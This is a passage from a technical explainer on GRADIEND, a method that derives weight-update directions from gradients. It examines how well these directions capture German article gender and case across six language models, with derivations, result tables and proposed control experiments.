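The encoded values can separate even though this loss has no term for gender, case or the values 1 and −1. This is because the gradient differences for "der" to "die" and for "die" to "der" point in roughly opposite directions, and the decoder can distinguish them only through h. Either change could get the positive sign, since reversing the signs of w, b and v leaves every output unchanged. Drechsel and colleagues therefore standardized the sign so that a given change of article always has the same sign.

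The lists w, v and c have n entries each and b is one number, so GRADIEND has 3n + 1 learned parameters. If all 109.1 million parameters of GermanBERT are selected, that makes about 327.3 million, which take up 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. For the 3.2-billion-parameter Llama model, GRADIEND has about 9.6 billion parameters, which take up 19 gigabytes at two bytes each, not counting anything else the training program stores.

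In the original bias study, Drechsel and Herbold selected every weight outside the prediction layers, including the word embeddings and the attention and feed-forward weights of every layer. BERT and GPT-2 use the same table of word vectors at the input and output, so changes to the embeddings may still affect the final scoring step in those models. The German paper refers only to "selected" parameters. For the September comparison, Drechsel and Herbold selected only the transformer blocks (the repeated layers between input and output), leaving out the embeddings and the output layer.

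### One training step

For the masculine–feminine transition in the nominative, a training step with GermanBERT runs like this:

1. The program takes 32 sentences from one cell, say masculine nominative, and blanks out the articles.
2. GermanBERT processes them with "der" as the target and again with "die", each time with a backward pass. This gives one factual and one alternative gradient for the whole batch, and D is their difference.
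3. The encoder turns the alternative gradient into h, and the decoder turns h into its estimate of D.
4. The optimizer, a standard one called Adam, adjusts w, b, v and c to reduce the squared error. GermanBERT's own weights stay as they were.

Each batch comes from one cell, because in a mixed batch the differences for "der" to "die" and "die" to "der" would partly cancel before they reached GRADIEND. The program cycles through the twelve cells, and D is zero for the ten that supply identity pairs.

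Drechsel and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps, or about 417 per cell, so only about 833 steps involve a real contrast. With 32 sentences per batch, each cell contributes about 13,300 sentences, less than half of the masculine nominative training set. Llama needed batches of four, which reduces this to about 1,700 sentences per cell and makes each gradient noisier.

PyTorch, the software library behind GRADIEND, by default draws the decoder's starting values from between −1 and 1, because the decoder has a single input. Gradient entries are far smaller. In the original study, Drechsel and Herbold instead used the encoder's narrower range for the decoder, which is about −0.0001 to 0.0001 with 109 million weights. They report that this improved training.

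### Why the alternative gradient goes in

The encoder formula shows why factual gradients, which the original GRADIEND encodes, work badly for German articles. If the model is almost certain of "der", or of "die" in a feminine sentence, g is close to zero, so w · g is too and h is about tanh(b). Both directions then get nearly the same encoded value, and the decoder cannot produce opposite outputs from it.

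Making w very large would separate the two, but it would also amplify noise, which fits the unstable training that Drechsel and colleagues observed. The German version encodes alternative gradients, which stay large in such sentences.

However, with this change the encoder receives an ordinary factual gradient for identity pairs, because their alternative target is the correct article. This gradient is again close to zero when the model is confident, so the encoder can output roughly zero for these sentences by keeping b near zero. A value near zero for a feminine dative sentence may therefore reflect a small gradient rather than anything the encoder has learned about the feminine dative.

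### Seeds, selection and cost

Training sometimes fails. In the original study, Drechsel and Herbold found that some runs gave male and female examples the same extreme value, and that the first few steps determined whether this happened. For each model's gender feature, they ran training three times with different random seeds and measured the correlation between the encoded values and the expected labels, with neutral text labelled zero. For the smaller BERT model, the correlations were 0.71, 0.08 and 0.71.

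They left the cause to future research. One possible cause is that tanh is almost flat where its output is near 1 or −1. Once both groups have the same extreme value, small changes to w barely affect h, so the gradient for w is too small to help the optimizer much.

For the German articles, Drechsel and colleagues again trained three seeds per transition and kept the run whose encoder output had the highest correlation with the labels on validation data. The labels were 1 and −1 for the two directions of the transition and 0 for identity pairs, with 100 examples per cell. This criterion checks only the encoder, but the later experiments apply and compare the decoder's output. The seed that separates gradients best may not have the most accurate decoder.

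One run took about an hour for the smaller models on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A Llama run took about three hours on three A100s. Each model needed 57 runs, one for each combination of 19 transitions and three seeds. That is roughly 57 processor-hours for a small model and over 500 for Llama. The gender runs in the original study were longer, taking 23,653 steps and between 3.5 and 24 hours. Memory was also a constraint, since the stored validation gradients for the smaller BERT model alone filled about 270 gigabytes.

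### The decoder as a signed average

The rest of this part uses the formulas above to derive what an ideal decoder would contain, without training one. It therefore describes what GRADIEND should tend towards, not what anyone has measured.

Suppose the encoder is finished, so that every batch i has a fixed encoded value hᵢ. Finding the best v and c is then ordinary line fitting, done separately for each weight: plot D against h and draw the straight line with the smallest squared error. The slope is that weight's entry in v, and the intercept is its entry in c. Writing h̄ and D̄ for the averages over all batches, the solution is:

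v = Σ (hᵢ − h̄) Dᵢ / Σ (hᵢ − h̄)²

c = D̄ − h̄ v

Now let the encoder be perfect, with h = 1 for masculine nominative batches, h = −1 for feminine nominative batches and h = 0 for the other ten cells. All twelve cells appear equally often, so h̄ is zero. If D(masc) and D(fem) are the average gradient differences of the two trained cells, the solution becomes:

v = (D(masc) − D(fem)) / 2

c = (D(masc) + D(fem)) / 12

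The decoder vector is a signed average of the gradient differences. In the September comparison, Drechsel and Herbold define the contrastive mean in the same way, by giving each difference a plus or minus sign according to its class and then averaging. Under these assumptions, GRADIEND takes thousands of optimization steps to approach a vector that a researcher could compute directly as an average.

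A trained GRADIEND will differ somewhat from this ideal because its encoded values are not exactly 1, −1 and 0, its encoder and decoder learn at the same time, and training includes weight decay, which pulls all the learned numbers slightly towards zero. Measuring the angle between a trained decoder vector and the contrastive mean of the same gradients would show how much these differences matter.

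#### What identity pairs do to the decoder

The formula for v also shows that identity pairs do little to protect the other cells. Their gradient difference is zero, so they add nothing to the sum in the numerator. v remains a weighted sum of gradient differences from the two trained cells, whatever encoded values the identity pairs receive. Suppose one weight affects the choice between "der" and "die" for both masculine subjects and feminine recipients. Its entry in v depends only on the masculine and feminine nominative sentences, and the feminine dative identity pairs do not reduce it relative to the other entries.

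Identity pairs train only the encoder to output zero, and the encoder isn't used when applying the update. Protecting the feminine dative would require a different loss, such as one that applies the update during training and penalizes any change in the model's predictions for feminine dative sentences.

Identity pairs do change c. Without them, D̄ would be an average over two cells, and c would be (D(masc) + D(fem)) / 2. The ten extra cells reduce c to a sixth of that size.

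The model with four weights shows why the size of c matters. Its masculine nominative context was (2, 0). Let the feminine nominative context be (0, 2), which makes "die" the preferred article. The gradient differences and the resulting decoder are:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(masc), "der" to "die" | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D(fem), "die" to "der" | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
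| v | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| c without identity pairs | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| c with identity pairs | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

Adding v to the weights raises "die" relative to "der" by the same amount in both contexts, so v produces a general preference for "die". Adding c raises "die" in the masculine context and "der" in the feminine one, so it weakens the link between the context and the right article.

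The update for "der" to "die" is v + c. Without identity pairs, this equals D(masc) and does not affect the feminine context. Adding identity pairs removes most of c, so a full step moves the logit gap by 4.67 in the masculine context and by 3.33 in the feminine one. In this small model, identity pairs therefore make the update less specific to its transition, although they are meant to make it more specific.

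A real network need not behave like this. The same split would follow if the backward signals in the outer products were exact opposites for the two cells. The decoder vector v would then combine the contrast between the two words with whatever the masculine and feminine contexts share, and c would combine that contrast with whatever distinguishes the contexts, including gender. The signals should be nearly opposite close to the output. In earlier layers they depend more on the context, so some information about gender can enter v there.

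Two findings from the original bias study fit the derivation. Its training data had no identity pairs, so c should have its full size and weaken the association between names and pronouns. Drechsel and Herbold did find that setting h to zero, which leaves only c, gives a suitable direction for reducing gender bias. They also found that a positive multiple of v shifts predictions towards male names and a negative multiple shifts them towards female names, as a general preference would.

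### Pruning

Most entries of an update direction are tiny, so GRADIEND can drop many of them. In the software paper, Drechsel and Herbold introduced two kinds of pruning. Pre-pruning averages the gradients of a few examples before training and keeps only the weights with the largest averages. Post-pruning ranks the weights after training, using GRADIEND's learned values.

They tested both on the masculine–feminine transition in the nominative. Keeping 10 per cent of the weights before training achieved most of the available memory savings, which can reach a factor of about three. Training time fell less, because each gradient still requires a full forward and backward pass through the language model. For a model the size of GermanBERT, keeping 10 per cent would reduce GRADIEND from 327 million learned parameters to about 33 million.

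The German study compares directions by their thousand largest entries, so pruning is safe for that comparison only if it preserves those entries. Keeping 10 per cent of the weights gave a result close to the one without pruning. With 1 per cent, at least 90 per cent of the original top thousand remained in most settings. Averaging over more than eight examples brought little further benefit. Pruning also did little harm to encoder quality or the effect on article probabilities unless it was very aggressive.

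If the kept 1 per cent were chosen at random, it would contain about ten of the thousand. So a rough average over a handful of examples picks out nearly all the weights that full training ranks highest. One would expect this if the decoder vector is close to an average of gradients, but it is weak evidence, because 1 per cent of GermanBERT is still about a million weights. The test also covered only one transition and one seed, and Drechsel and Herbold call the resulting default settings provisional.

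### Other sources of update directions

GRADIEND is one of several ways to get a direction in parameter space. They differ in how much work they require and in whether the researcher has to name the feature beforehand:

| Source of the direction | What it needs | Feature named in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND | Sentences with factual and alternative targets, their gradients, and a training run for the encoder and decoder | Yes |
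| Contrastive mean of gradients | The same sentences and gradients, with no further training | Yes |
| Task vectors and weight arithmetic | Fine-tuned copies of the model | Yes, through the choice of training data |
| Gradient Atoms | Gradients for a whole fine-tuning dataset, an estimate of curvature, and a dictionary-learning run | No |

#### The contrastive mean

To compute a contrastive mean, a researcher takes the difference between the same two gradients for each example, flips its sign for one of the two classes, and keeps a running average. Without the sign flip, the average would be the full-sized c from the derivation, which favours the wrong word in every context.

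Averaging requires no comparison of seeds or choice of learning rate. In the September comparison, Drechsel and Herbold found that the averaging methods consistently took less compute than their encoder–decoder counterparts, and that averaged parameter gradients gave the strongest interventions overall. Averaging also makes it easy to study a single layer, because the direction for that layer is its part of the full average. With GRADIEND, fitting a direction to one layer requires another training run.

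The encoder directly provides a score for new gradients. For the contrastive mean, Drechsel and Herbold instead use the cosine similarity between a new gradient and the average direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, on a scale from −1 to 1.

#### Differences between fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the changes, which can serve as an update direction. Drechsel and Herbold describe task vectors (Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) and weight arithmetic (Fierro and Roger, 2026) as inferring a direction indirectly in this way, since the difference in weights is in effect an accumulation of many gradient steps.

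The connection with gradient differences is exact for a single step of plain gradient descent. Suppose one copy of a model is trained on sentences with the factual article, and another copy on the same sentences with the alternative. Each copy's weights move against its own gradient. The weights of the alternative copy minus those of the factual copy therefore equal the factual gradient minus the alternative gradient, all multiplied by the step size, which is a multiple of D. After more steps the equality no longer holds, because each copy computes its next gradient from weights that have already changed.

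Those further steps can help with larger changes, because fine-tuning recalculates the gradient along the way. But fine-tuning requires a full training run for every direction, and its target is less precise. A model fine-tuned on German encyclopedia sentences with altered articles also learns about encyclopedia sentences, so its difference from the starting model combines both effects unless a second copy, trained on the unaltered text, is used to cancel the common part.

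#### Gradient Atoms

All the methods so far start from a chosen feature. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) instead looks for directions shared by groups of training documents, without specifying any behaviour beforehand. The model was the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses. Only 2.2 million added parameters were trainable, and each document contributed one gradient with respect to those parameters.

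Rosser then compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers and rescaled them by an estimate of the loss's curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends in each direction. Rosser argues that without this correction, directions with high curvature would dominate and hide meaningful patterns. GRADIEND makes no such correction, so a weight can rank high in its decoder vector because gradients at that point in the network are generally large, for instance because the matrix receives large inputs.

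Rosser then used dictionary learning to find 500 directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few atoms approximates any document's gradient. Each atom's coherence score measures how similar the original gradients were among the 20 documents whose approximations gave it the most weight, with 1 meaning identical directions. Only five atoms scored above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. The top five corresponded to short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories.

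Five atoms, chosen to cover a range of coherence, were tested as weight updates. The atom for bulleted lists raised the share of responses containing them from 33 to 94 per cent when applied in one direction and lowered it to zero when applied in the other. Another atom stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done in half of its responses. Rosser writes that all five atoms could suppress their behaviour to near zero, but the one for computer code only reduced it from 42 to 28 per cent. Coherence predicted these effects poorly. The bulleted-list atom had a coherence score of 0.10, while the yes/no atom, at 0.65, increased its behaviour by only 12 percentage points.

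A researcher studying German articles can't choose to have an atom represent the feminine dative. The dictionary contains whatever patterns account for most of the gradients, and in this dataset those were types of task. Three of the 50 most coherent atoms were for grammar correction, but they represented a task users ask for rather than the rules the model follows when it writes. A dataset built around articles might produce more useful atoms, though a researcher would still have to work out which feature, if any, each one represents.

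## What the encoder separates

Before adding any update to a language model, Drechsel and colleagues tested whether the encoder could tell the two directions of a transition apart by giving it gradients from test sentences and examining the encoded values. For the masculine–feminine transition in the nominative, a masculine sentence with "die" as its alternative target should get a value near one end of the scale, and a feminine sentence with "der" as its alternative should get one near the other. Identity pairs should get values near zero, as should the neutral news sentences, which were not used in training.

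### Six models and nineteen transitions

The summary measure is the Pearson correlation between the encoded values and the labels one would expect:

r = Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here hᵢ is the encoded value of example i, yᵢ is its label, and h̄ and ȳ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the encoded values rise with the labels in a straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The labels are again 1 and −1 for the two swaps and 0 for identity pairs. Drechsel and colleagues cut the twelve test sets to the same size so that every cell counts equally. The correlation excludes the neutral sentences.

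Ten of the twelve cells have the label 0, so an encoder can separate the two trained cells perfectly and still get a low correlation if its values for identity pairs scatter. The table gives the results for the 19 transitions, multiplied by 100 as in the paper. The averages are simple means of the published values.

| Model | Parameters | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109 million | 90.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 |
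| GermanGPT-2 | 124 million | 51.0 | 71.1 | 61.6 |
| EuroBERT | 212 million | 50.6 | 72.9 | 59.2 |
| GBERT | 336 million | 95.3 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| ModernGBERT | 1.06 billion | 81.3 | 95.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama | 3.2 billion | 50.5 | 67.0 | 57.9 |

Size does not explain the gap, since GermanGPT-2 is only slightly larger than GermanBERT but averages 34 points lower. The three high-scoring models are all masked models trained for German. Among the lower-scoring models, EuroBERT and Llama are multilingual, and GermanGPT-2 and Llama predict from left to right. Each score comes from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

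The published correlations appear to contain a mistake. The values for the nominative–dative transition in the feminine ("die" and "der") and in the masculine ("der" and "dem") are identical to one decimal place in all six models. These transitions involve different articles, so six matches by chance are very unlikely, and one column is probably a copy of the other. The duplicate appears in both the preprint by Drechsel and colleagues and the ACL version, and neither shows which column is right. The error does not affect the ranges above, because every model's lowest and highest values come from other transitions.

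### Where the other gradients land

In all six models, the encoder gave the two trained swaps values of opposite sign and the neutral sentences values close to zero. Its values for everything else differed between models.

Some test gradients involve the trained pair of articles but come from other cells. After training on the masculine and feminine nominative, for example, Drechsel and colleagues gave the encoder gradients from feminine dative sentences with "die" in place of "der". In the masked models, the encoder often gave these gradients the same sign as the trained swap from "der" to "die", while in the left-to-right models its output often stayed around zero.

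In training, the swap from "der" to "die" always came from sentences with masculine nouns, and the opposite swap always came from sentences with feminine nouns. The encoder could therefore have used either the noun's gender or the target word. "Ich gebe ___ Katze Wasser" (I give the cat water) with "die" as the target separates the two, because the noun is feminine but "die" was the target for masculine nouns in training. In masked models, the encoded value often followed the target word rather than the noun's gender.

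Identity pairs stayed near zero in the three German masked models. Most also did in EuroBERT, but those whose article belonged to the trained transition shifted towards that article's sign. For example, a feminine dative sentence with "der" as both targets moved towards the value for swaps whose target is "der". The left-to-right models showed the same shift, and their identity pairs for the other articles also spread across much of the scale.

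Drechsel and colleagues attribute the spread to the article classifier they added. For EuroBERT, they suggest that a multilingual model may represent the distinctions between German articles less sharply.

### What the target word alone would produce

Drechsel and colleagues take the shared signs as a hint that the models do not distinguish the cells. But every gradient depends on its target word, so an encoder could separate "der" from "die" without using information about gender or case.

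A small calculation shows how far this goes. Take the gradient at the logits (each word's probability, minus one for the target) and let the encoder ignore everything except two of its entries:

h = tanh(entry for "der" − entry for "die")

The following probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Sentence | Target | Probability of "der" | Probability of "die" | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative, swap | die | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
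| Feminine nominative, swap | der | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| Feminine dative, "die" in place of "der" | die | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Feminine dative, identity pair, confident model | der | 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Feminine dative, identity pair, unsure model | der | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.66 |
| Neuter nominative, identity pair | das | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When the model is confident, this encoder passes every part of the check. It separates the swaps, puts identity pairs near zero and gives an article pair the same sign in another cell. When the model is less confident, identity pairs shift towards the sign of their article, as they did in EuroBERT. Neutral sentences would get values near zero because neither article is the target and both usually have low probability.

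Grammar affects this calculation only through the model's probabilities, which a model can produce by applying a rule or by memorization. The calculation simplifies the real setup by using gradients for the logits, whereas the encoder receives gradients for the weights. But the weight gradients depend on the logit gradients through the chain rule, and if the logit gradients are enough to meet the training objective, training won't push the encoder to use anything subtler.

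This could also explain the gap between the models. The gradients of the left-to-right models pass through a classifier that often picks the wrong article. Its predictions are therefore less confident than GermanBERT's, so its identity pairs should drift more. Comparing each model's article probabilities with its correlations would test this.

An even cruder encoder ignores the model's confidence as well. It outputs −1 when the target is "der", 1 when it is "die" and 0 otherwise. For the masculine–feminine transition in the nominative, it gets both swaps right, but it also assigns −1 or 1 to the feminine accusative, dative and genitive cells, which should be at zero. With twelve cells of equal size, its correlation is 64. For the eight transitions without "der", the same kind of encoder scores 71, because only two other cells share the trained articles.

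EuroBERT, GermanGPT-2 and Llama average between 58 and 62, so their correlations are no evidence that the encoder uses more than the target word. GermanBERT and GBERT score far above 71, so their encoders use something besides the target word, but the size of the gradient alone would be enough to explain their scores.

The same reasoning weakens the evidence for memorization. A gradient towards "die" includes the output vector of "die" regardless of the cell, so one would expect shared signs under either hypothesis.

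### English pronouns

In the original bias study, Drechsel and Herbold ran the same check on "he" and "she" in seven models, computing two correlations. The first uses only examples like those in training, labeled 1 and −1, and averages 97.8. The second adds neutral examples, labeled 0, and averages 87.5. Some neutral examples mask a word unrelated to gender in the same sentences, and others use separate sentences without gendered words.

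The second correlation varies much more, from 66.0 for the larger BERT model to 98.4 for GPT-2. GPT-2 and the two Llama models also gave nearly the same encoded values in all three training runs, with average differences below 0.01.

Training for English included no identity pairs or neutral text, so it did not require the encoder to output values near zero. Drechsel and Herbold infer that the encoder learned a scale with two opposite ends, not just a division into two classes. A simpler reading is that the gradient for an unrelated word has little in common with the gradients for "he" or "she", so the weighted sum inside the encoder stays small.

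In the pronoun data, the pronoun also always matches the gender of the name. The encoder received factual gradients, so every gradient for "she" came from a sentence with a female name. To separate the effects of pronoun and name, one could feed the encoder the gradient for "he" from "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could" and check which of the two its output matches.

The plain Llama model scores 99.3 on training-like data for "he" and "she", which are single tokens, but only 79 to 90 for race and religion. Drechsel and Herbold think the likely cause is that its tokenizer splits many of the race and religion target words into several tokens, while the gradient covers only the first token.

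For grammatical number ("he", "she" and "it" against "they"), Drechsel and Herbold trained for only 200 steps on a BERT model. The encoder separated singular from plural clearly and gave neutral text values near zero. Because three of the pronouns are singular, the encoder cannot simply match one word against another. But the test used the same pronouns as the training, so the encoder could have learned the four words instead of grammatical number.

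### Words left out of training

As a harder test of the gender encoder, Drechsel and Herbold masked four new word pairs in English Wikipedia ("woman" and "man", "girl" and "boy", "mother" and "father", and "daughter" and "son"), along with "she" and "he". The texts averaged about 400 words, compared with 17 in the training data. The encoder's values for "she" and "he" generalized well to these longer texts. In the two BERT models and the smaller DistilBERT, the encoder also separated the new words by gender, though less cleanly than the pronouns.

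For the sentiment experiment in the software paper, Drechsel and Herbold took the ten most frequent positive and the ten most frequent negative adjectives in a collection of tweets, using an existing word list to classify them. They split the data by word, with about 60 per cent of the words for training and the rest for validation and testing, so that no adjective used in training appeared in the test.

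The encoder separated the training words clearly and the held-out words more weakly. Within the negative group, "late", "sick" and "tired" got less negative values than the other words in their split. The test set has only about four words, so one unusual adjective can change the result considerably.

These experiments show that the encoder recognizes more than its training words, but it may still respond only to the target word and ignore the rest of the sentence. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors inside a model, so a gradient towards "woman" may resemble one towards "she" whatever sentence produced it. For adjectives, this is close to what Drechsel and Herbold wanted to find, because sentiment is a property of the word. But the case of a German article depends on its role in the sentence, so similarity between words isn't enough to identify it.

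### Comparing features by cross-encoding

An encoder accepts any gradient from the same model, including gradients for features it was not trained on. In the software paper, Drechsel and Herbold used this to compare features, a method they call cross-encoding. They trained 45 encoders on multilingual BERT, covering German articles, English pronouns, sentiment, race and religion.

To compare the masculine nominative with "he", they would proceed like this:

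1. Take every encoder that has the masculine nominative as one of its two classes.
2. Flip the signs where necessary, so that the masculine nominative is always at the positive end.
3. Give each encoder the gradients for "he" and average its encoded values.
4. Average the results over the encoders.

If two such encoders have averages of 0.4 and −0.1 for "he", the entry in the comparison table is their mean, 0.15. The reverse comparison uses the encoders trained on "he" and gradients for the masculine nominative, so it can give a different number.

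Drechsel and Herbold found that English "he" and "she" sometimes align with German masculine and feminine. They suggest that the model does not fully separate social gender from grammatical gender. But they call the finding exploratory because they had no null controls, which are comparisons between features that should be unrelated. Such comparisons would show how large a value arises without any real link. The results varied little between training runs, but this does not rule out an accidental resemblance between two words, which would also persist across runs.

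In everyday German, the articles "der" and "die" also serve as pronouns, as in "Der schläft" (he's asleep) and "Die schläft" (she's asleep). A multilingual model might therefore store the word "der" close to "he" and "die" close to "she", even if it kept the grammatical gender of objects such as forks and spoons entirely separate from the gender of people.

Drechsel and Herbold make this harder to exclude by how they sort the test gradients. When an encoder takes alternative gradients, they assign each one to the class of its alternative target. A sentence about a spoon with "die" as the target therefore counts as an example of the feminine nominative, although the German word for spoon is masculine.

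### Controls that could separate word from grammar

The most direct control would keep the articles constant and vary the grammar. "Der" is the right article in both the masculine nominative and the feminine dative, and "das" could be the alternative in both. An encoder trained on labels for these two gender-case combinations could not use the target word to tell them apart. If it still separated them for nouns outside its training data, the gradients would contain information about gender or case. Like a successful probe, this result would not show whether the model uses that information.

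Researchers need a separate control for gradient size. They could rescale all gradients to the same length before encoding them, or compare swaps and identity pairs whose gradients are already equally large. If identity pairs still encoded near zero, the model's confidence could not explain why.

Indefinite articles would test the encoder on new words. German uses "der" for both the masculine nominative and the feminine dative, but it has a different word for "a" in each, as in "ein Hund schläft" (a dog sleeps) and "Ich gebe einer Katze Wasser" (I give a cat water). One could give an encoder trained on "der" and "die" in the nominative feminine nominative sentences where "ein" or "einer" replaces the correct "eine". If the encoder represents the masculine nominative, "ein" should get a value like that of "der", and "einer" should not. If it responds to words that resemble "der", "einer" could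 score just as high.

A baseline would be easy to add to any of these. Training an encoder on two words with no grammatical contrast of this kind, such as "und" (and) and "oder" (or), would measure the correlation the method reaches from a difference between words alone. If that correlation were also above 90, the scores for GermanBERT and GBERT would provide little evidence about German grammar. Such encoders could also serve as the missing null controls for cross-encoding.

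## What happens when the update is applied to the model

Encoded values describe gradients and don't show how the model behaves once its weights have changed. To find out, Drechsel and colleagues added the decoded direction to the weights and measured the article probabilities again:

new weights = old weights + α (h v + c)

Here v and c are the decoder's learned vectors, and h is 1 or −1, depending on which way the swap should go. For the masculine–feminine transition in the nominative, one sign pushes the model from "der" to "die" and the other from "die" to "der". The positive step size α multiplies every entry of the direction.

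### Choosing the size of the step

A very small α has no useful effect, and a very large one damages the model. Drechsel and colleagues plotted this for GermanBERT using the feminine nominative–dative transition. As α grew, the probability of "die" rose up to a point, while the model became worse at predicting words in general. Once the model has degraded, a change in articles may only result from the damage.

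They therefore set a limit using a language modeling score, which measures general prediction quality on the neutral news sentences. For masked models, the score is the share of masked words that the model predicts correctly. For left-to-right models it is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. The selection has three steps:

1. Apply the update with each α from a fixed list.
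2. Discard every α that leaves the model with less than 99 per cent of its original score (or, for perplexity, with more than the original value divided by 0.99).
3. From the remaining values, choose the α that gives the target article the highest average probability in the trained cell.

For example, a model that predicted 40 per cent of the masked words correctly before the update would have to predict at least 39.6 per cent correctly afterwards. By default, the GRADIEND software uses a slightly simpler rule. According to Drechsel and Herbold, it takes the largest α that satisfies the limit and can then save the changed model. The two rules give the same α as long as the target probability keeps rising with α within the permitted range.

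This limit guards against general damage, but not against damage to other articles. The neutral sentences contain no determiners, so an update could disrupt the choice of article in all twelve cells without lowering the score.

The selected step size α also varies a lot. For ModernGBERT, the procedure chose 0.2 for two of the "der" to "die" updates and 0.001 for a third. The two larger steps raised "die" by 10.67 and 13.73 percentage points in their trained cells, and the smallest raised it by less than 0.01. Because the steps differ by a factor of 200, these results don't show that the model handles the three transitions differently.

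### Three patterns to look for

Suppose an update has made "die" more likely in sentences like "Der Löffel ist sauber" (the spoon is clean). Drechsel and colleagues distinguished three patterns in what else might change:

| Pattern | Where articles change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local rule | Only in the masculine nominative | "der Löffel" shifts towards "die Löffel" |
| Generalized rule | Also in grammatically related cells | "dem Löffel" shifts towards "der Löffel", the feminine form in the same case |
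| Spillover | In unrelated cells that also use "der" | "Ich gebe der Katze Wasser" shifts towards "die Katze" |

They would expect either rule pattern if the model tracks grammar, and spillover if it relies on the surface word.

The feminine dative and genitive are the most informative cells because the patterns lead to different predictions there. If the update acts as a local rule, nothing should change in these cells. If it makes the model treat nouns as more feminine, "der" should become more likely in "Ich gebe der Katze Wasser" (I give the cat water), since it is already the feminine dative form. If the update spills over, "der" should lose probability to "die".

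Drechsel and colleagues reported seven updates for each model, all starting from "der". Three push towards "die", two towards "dem" and two towards "des". Each update therefore has one trained "der" cell and two untrained ones.

### What changed in the six models

For the masculine–feminine transition in the nominative, the table gives the average change in the probability of "die", in percentage points:

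| Model | α | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine genitive | Feminine dative | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| GBERT | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.2 | 10.67 | 3.09 | 7.28 | 1.26 |
| EuroBERT | 0.01 | 7.36 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

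"Die" gained most in the trained cell in every model, but it also gained in both feminine cells, sometimes by only a few thousandths of a point. EuroBERT comes closest to the local pattern, with a shift in the feminine dative about 7 per cent as large as in the trained cell, compared with 68 per cent in ModernGBERT.

Drechsel and colleagues plotted all 72 such measurements per model for this update, one for each combination of the 12 cells and six articles. Some changes matched the generalized rule, while others were absent or went the wrong way. The clearest mismatches were in the probability of "der" in the feminine dative and genitive, where the results followed the spillover pattern. The researchers conclude that the models show both structured generalization and effects tied to the word.

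Cells with the same article and case also often changed together. The reverse update, from "die" to "der", raised the probability of "des" in the masculine genitive, as a general shift towards masculine forms would. It also raised it in the neuter genitive, which such a shift wouldn't explain. But spaCy confused these two cells more than any others, so mislabelled sentences could account for part of the similarity.

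#### Does spillover shrink in larger models?

Llama was the only model without the change in "der" in the feminine dative and genitive, and Drechsel and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorize less. (They describe the change in the other models as an increase in "der", but only a decrease would fit their account of spillover.)

Their figures for "die" give this idea little support. In Llama, "die" rose by 0.02 points in the feminine dative and 0.03 in the trained cell. Relative to the trained effect, Llama's spillover is about as large as ModernGBERT's, although rounding makes the ratio very rough. ModernGBERT is also the second-largest of the six models and has the largest spillover in percentage points.

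#### Updates that work better in the wrong cell

In 13 of the 42 updates, the target article rose more in an untrained cell than in the trained one. The masculine nominative–genitive transition, which pushes from "der" to "des", is the most consistent example. In five of the six models, "des" gained more in the feminine genitive than in the masculine nominative, where it was supposed to gain. The table gives the changes for three of them, again in percentage points:

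| Model | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine genitive | Feminine dative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.57 | 2.62 | 0.11 |
| Llama | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Case seems to explain why the feminine genitive responded so much more than the feminine dative. The article can't explain the difference, because both cells use "der". "Des" is a genitive article, and a model likely gives it some probability in any genitive context, even when the noun has the wrong gender. The masculine nominative–dative transition, which pushes towards "dem", also fits this explanation. In ModernGBERT, it raised "dem" by 7.22 points in the feminine dative but by only 0.65 in the feminine genitive.

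The updates also affect cells unrelated to the trained change, but how strongly seems to depend on grammatical case. Drechsel and colleagues don't discuss this regularity, but it complicates the idea that spillover is purely a surface effect.

### Neutral text and the German benchmark

To check that the updates had not simply damaged the models, Drechsel and colleagues also measured the target article's probability in the neutral sentences. Across all six models, 26 of the 42 changes are significant, although they describe the changes as mostly not significant. Their description is true of the three smaller masked models. Most of the significant changes are tiny, and none in GermanGPT-2 or Llama is larger than 0.01 points.

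The exception is ModernGBERT, where the update from "der" to "die" in the nominative raised "die" by 1.26 points in neutral text, even though "die" usually makes no sense there. Some of the 7.28-point increase in the feminine dative may therefore reflect a general preference for "die". The calculation with an ideal decoder predicts such a preference, because the vector v favours one word over the other in every context.

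In GermanBERT, the same update raised the probability of "die" by 0.05 points in neutral text and by only 0.04 in the trained cell. The larger change in neutral text is still not significant, because the probability varies much more from blank to blank there.

As a broader check, they ran SuperGLEBer, a collection of 29 German language tasks. Scores are out of 100, with a margin of about 0.4 either way:

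| Model | Before | After the seven updates |
|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 70.7 | 70.1 to 70.2 |
| GBERT | 76.7 | 76.6 to 76.8 |
| EuroBERT | 68.3 | 67.0 to 68.4 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 45.4 | 45.3 |

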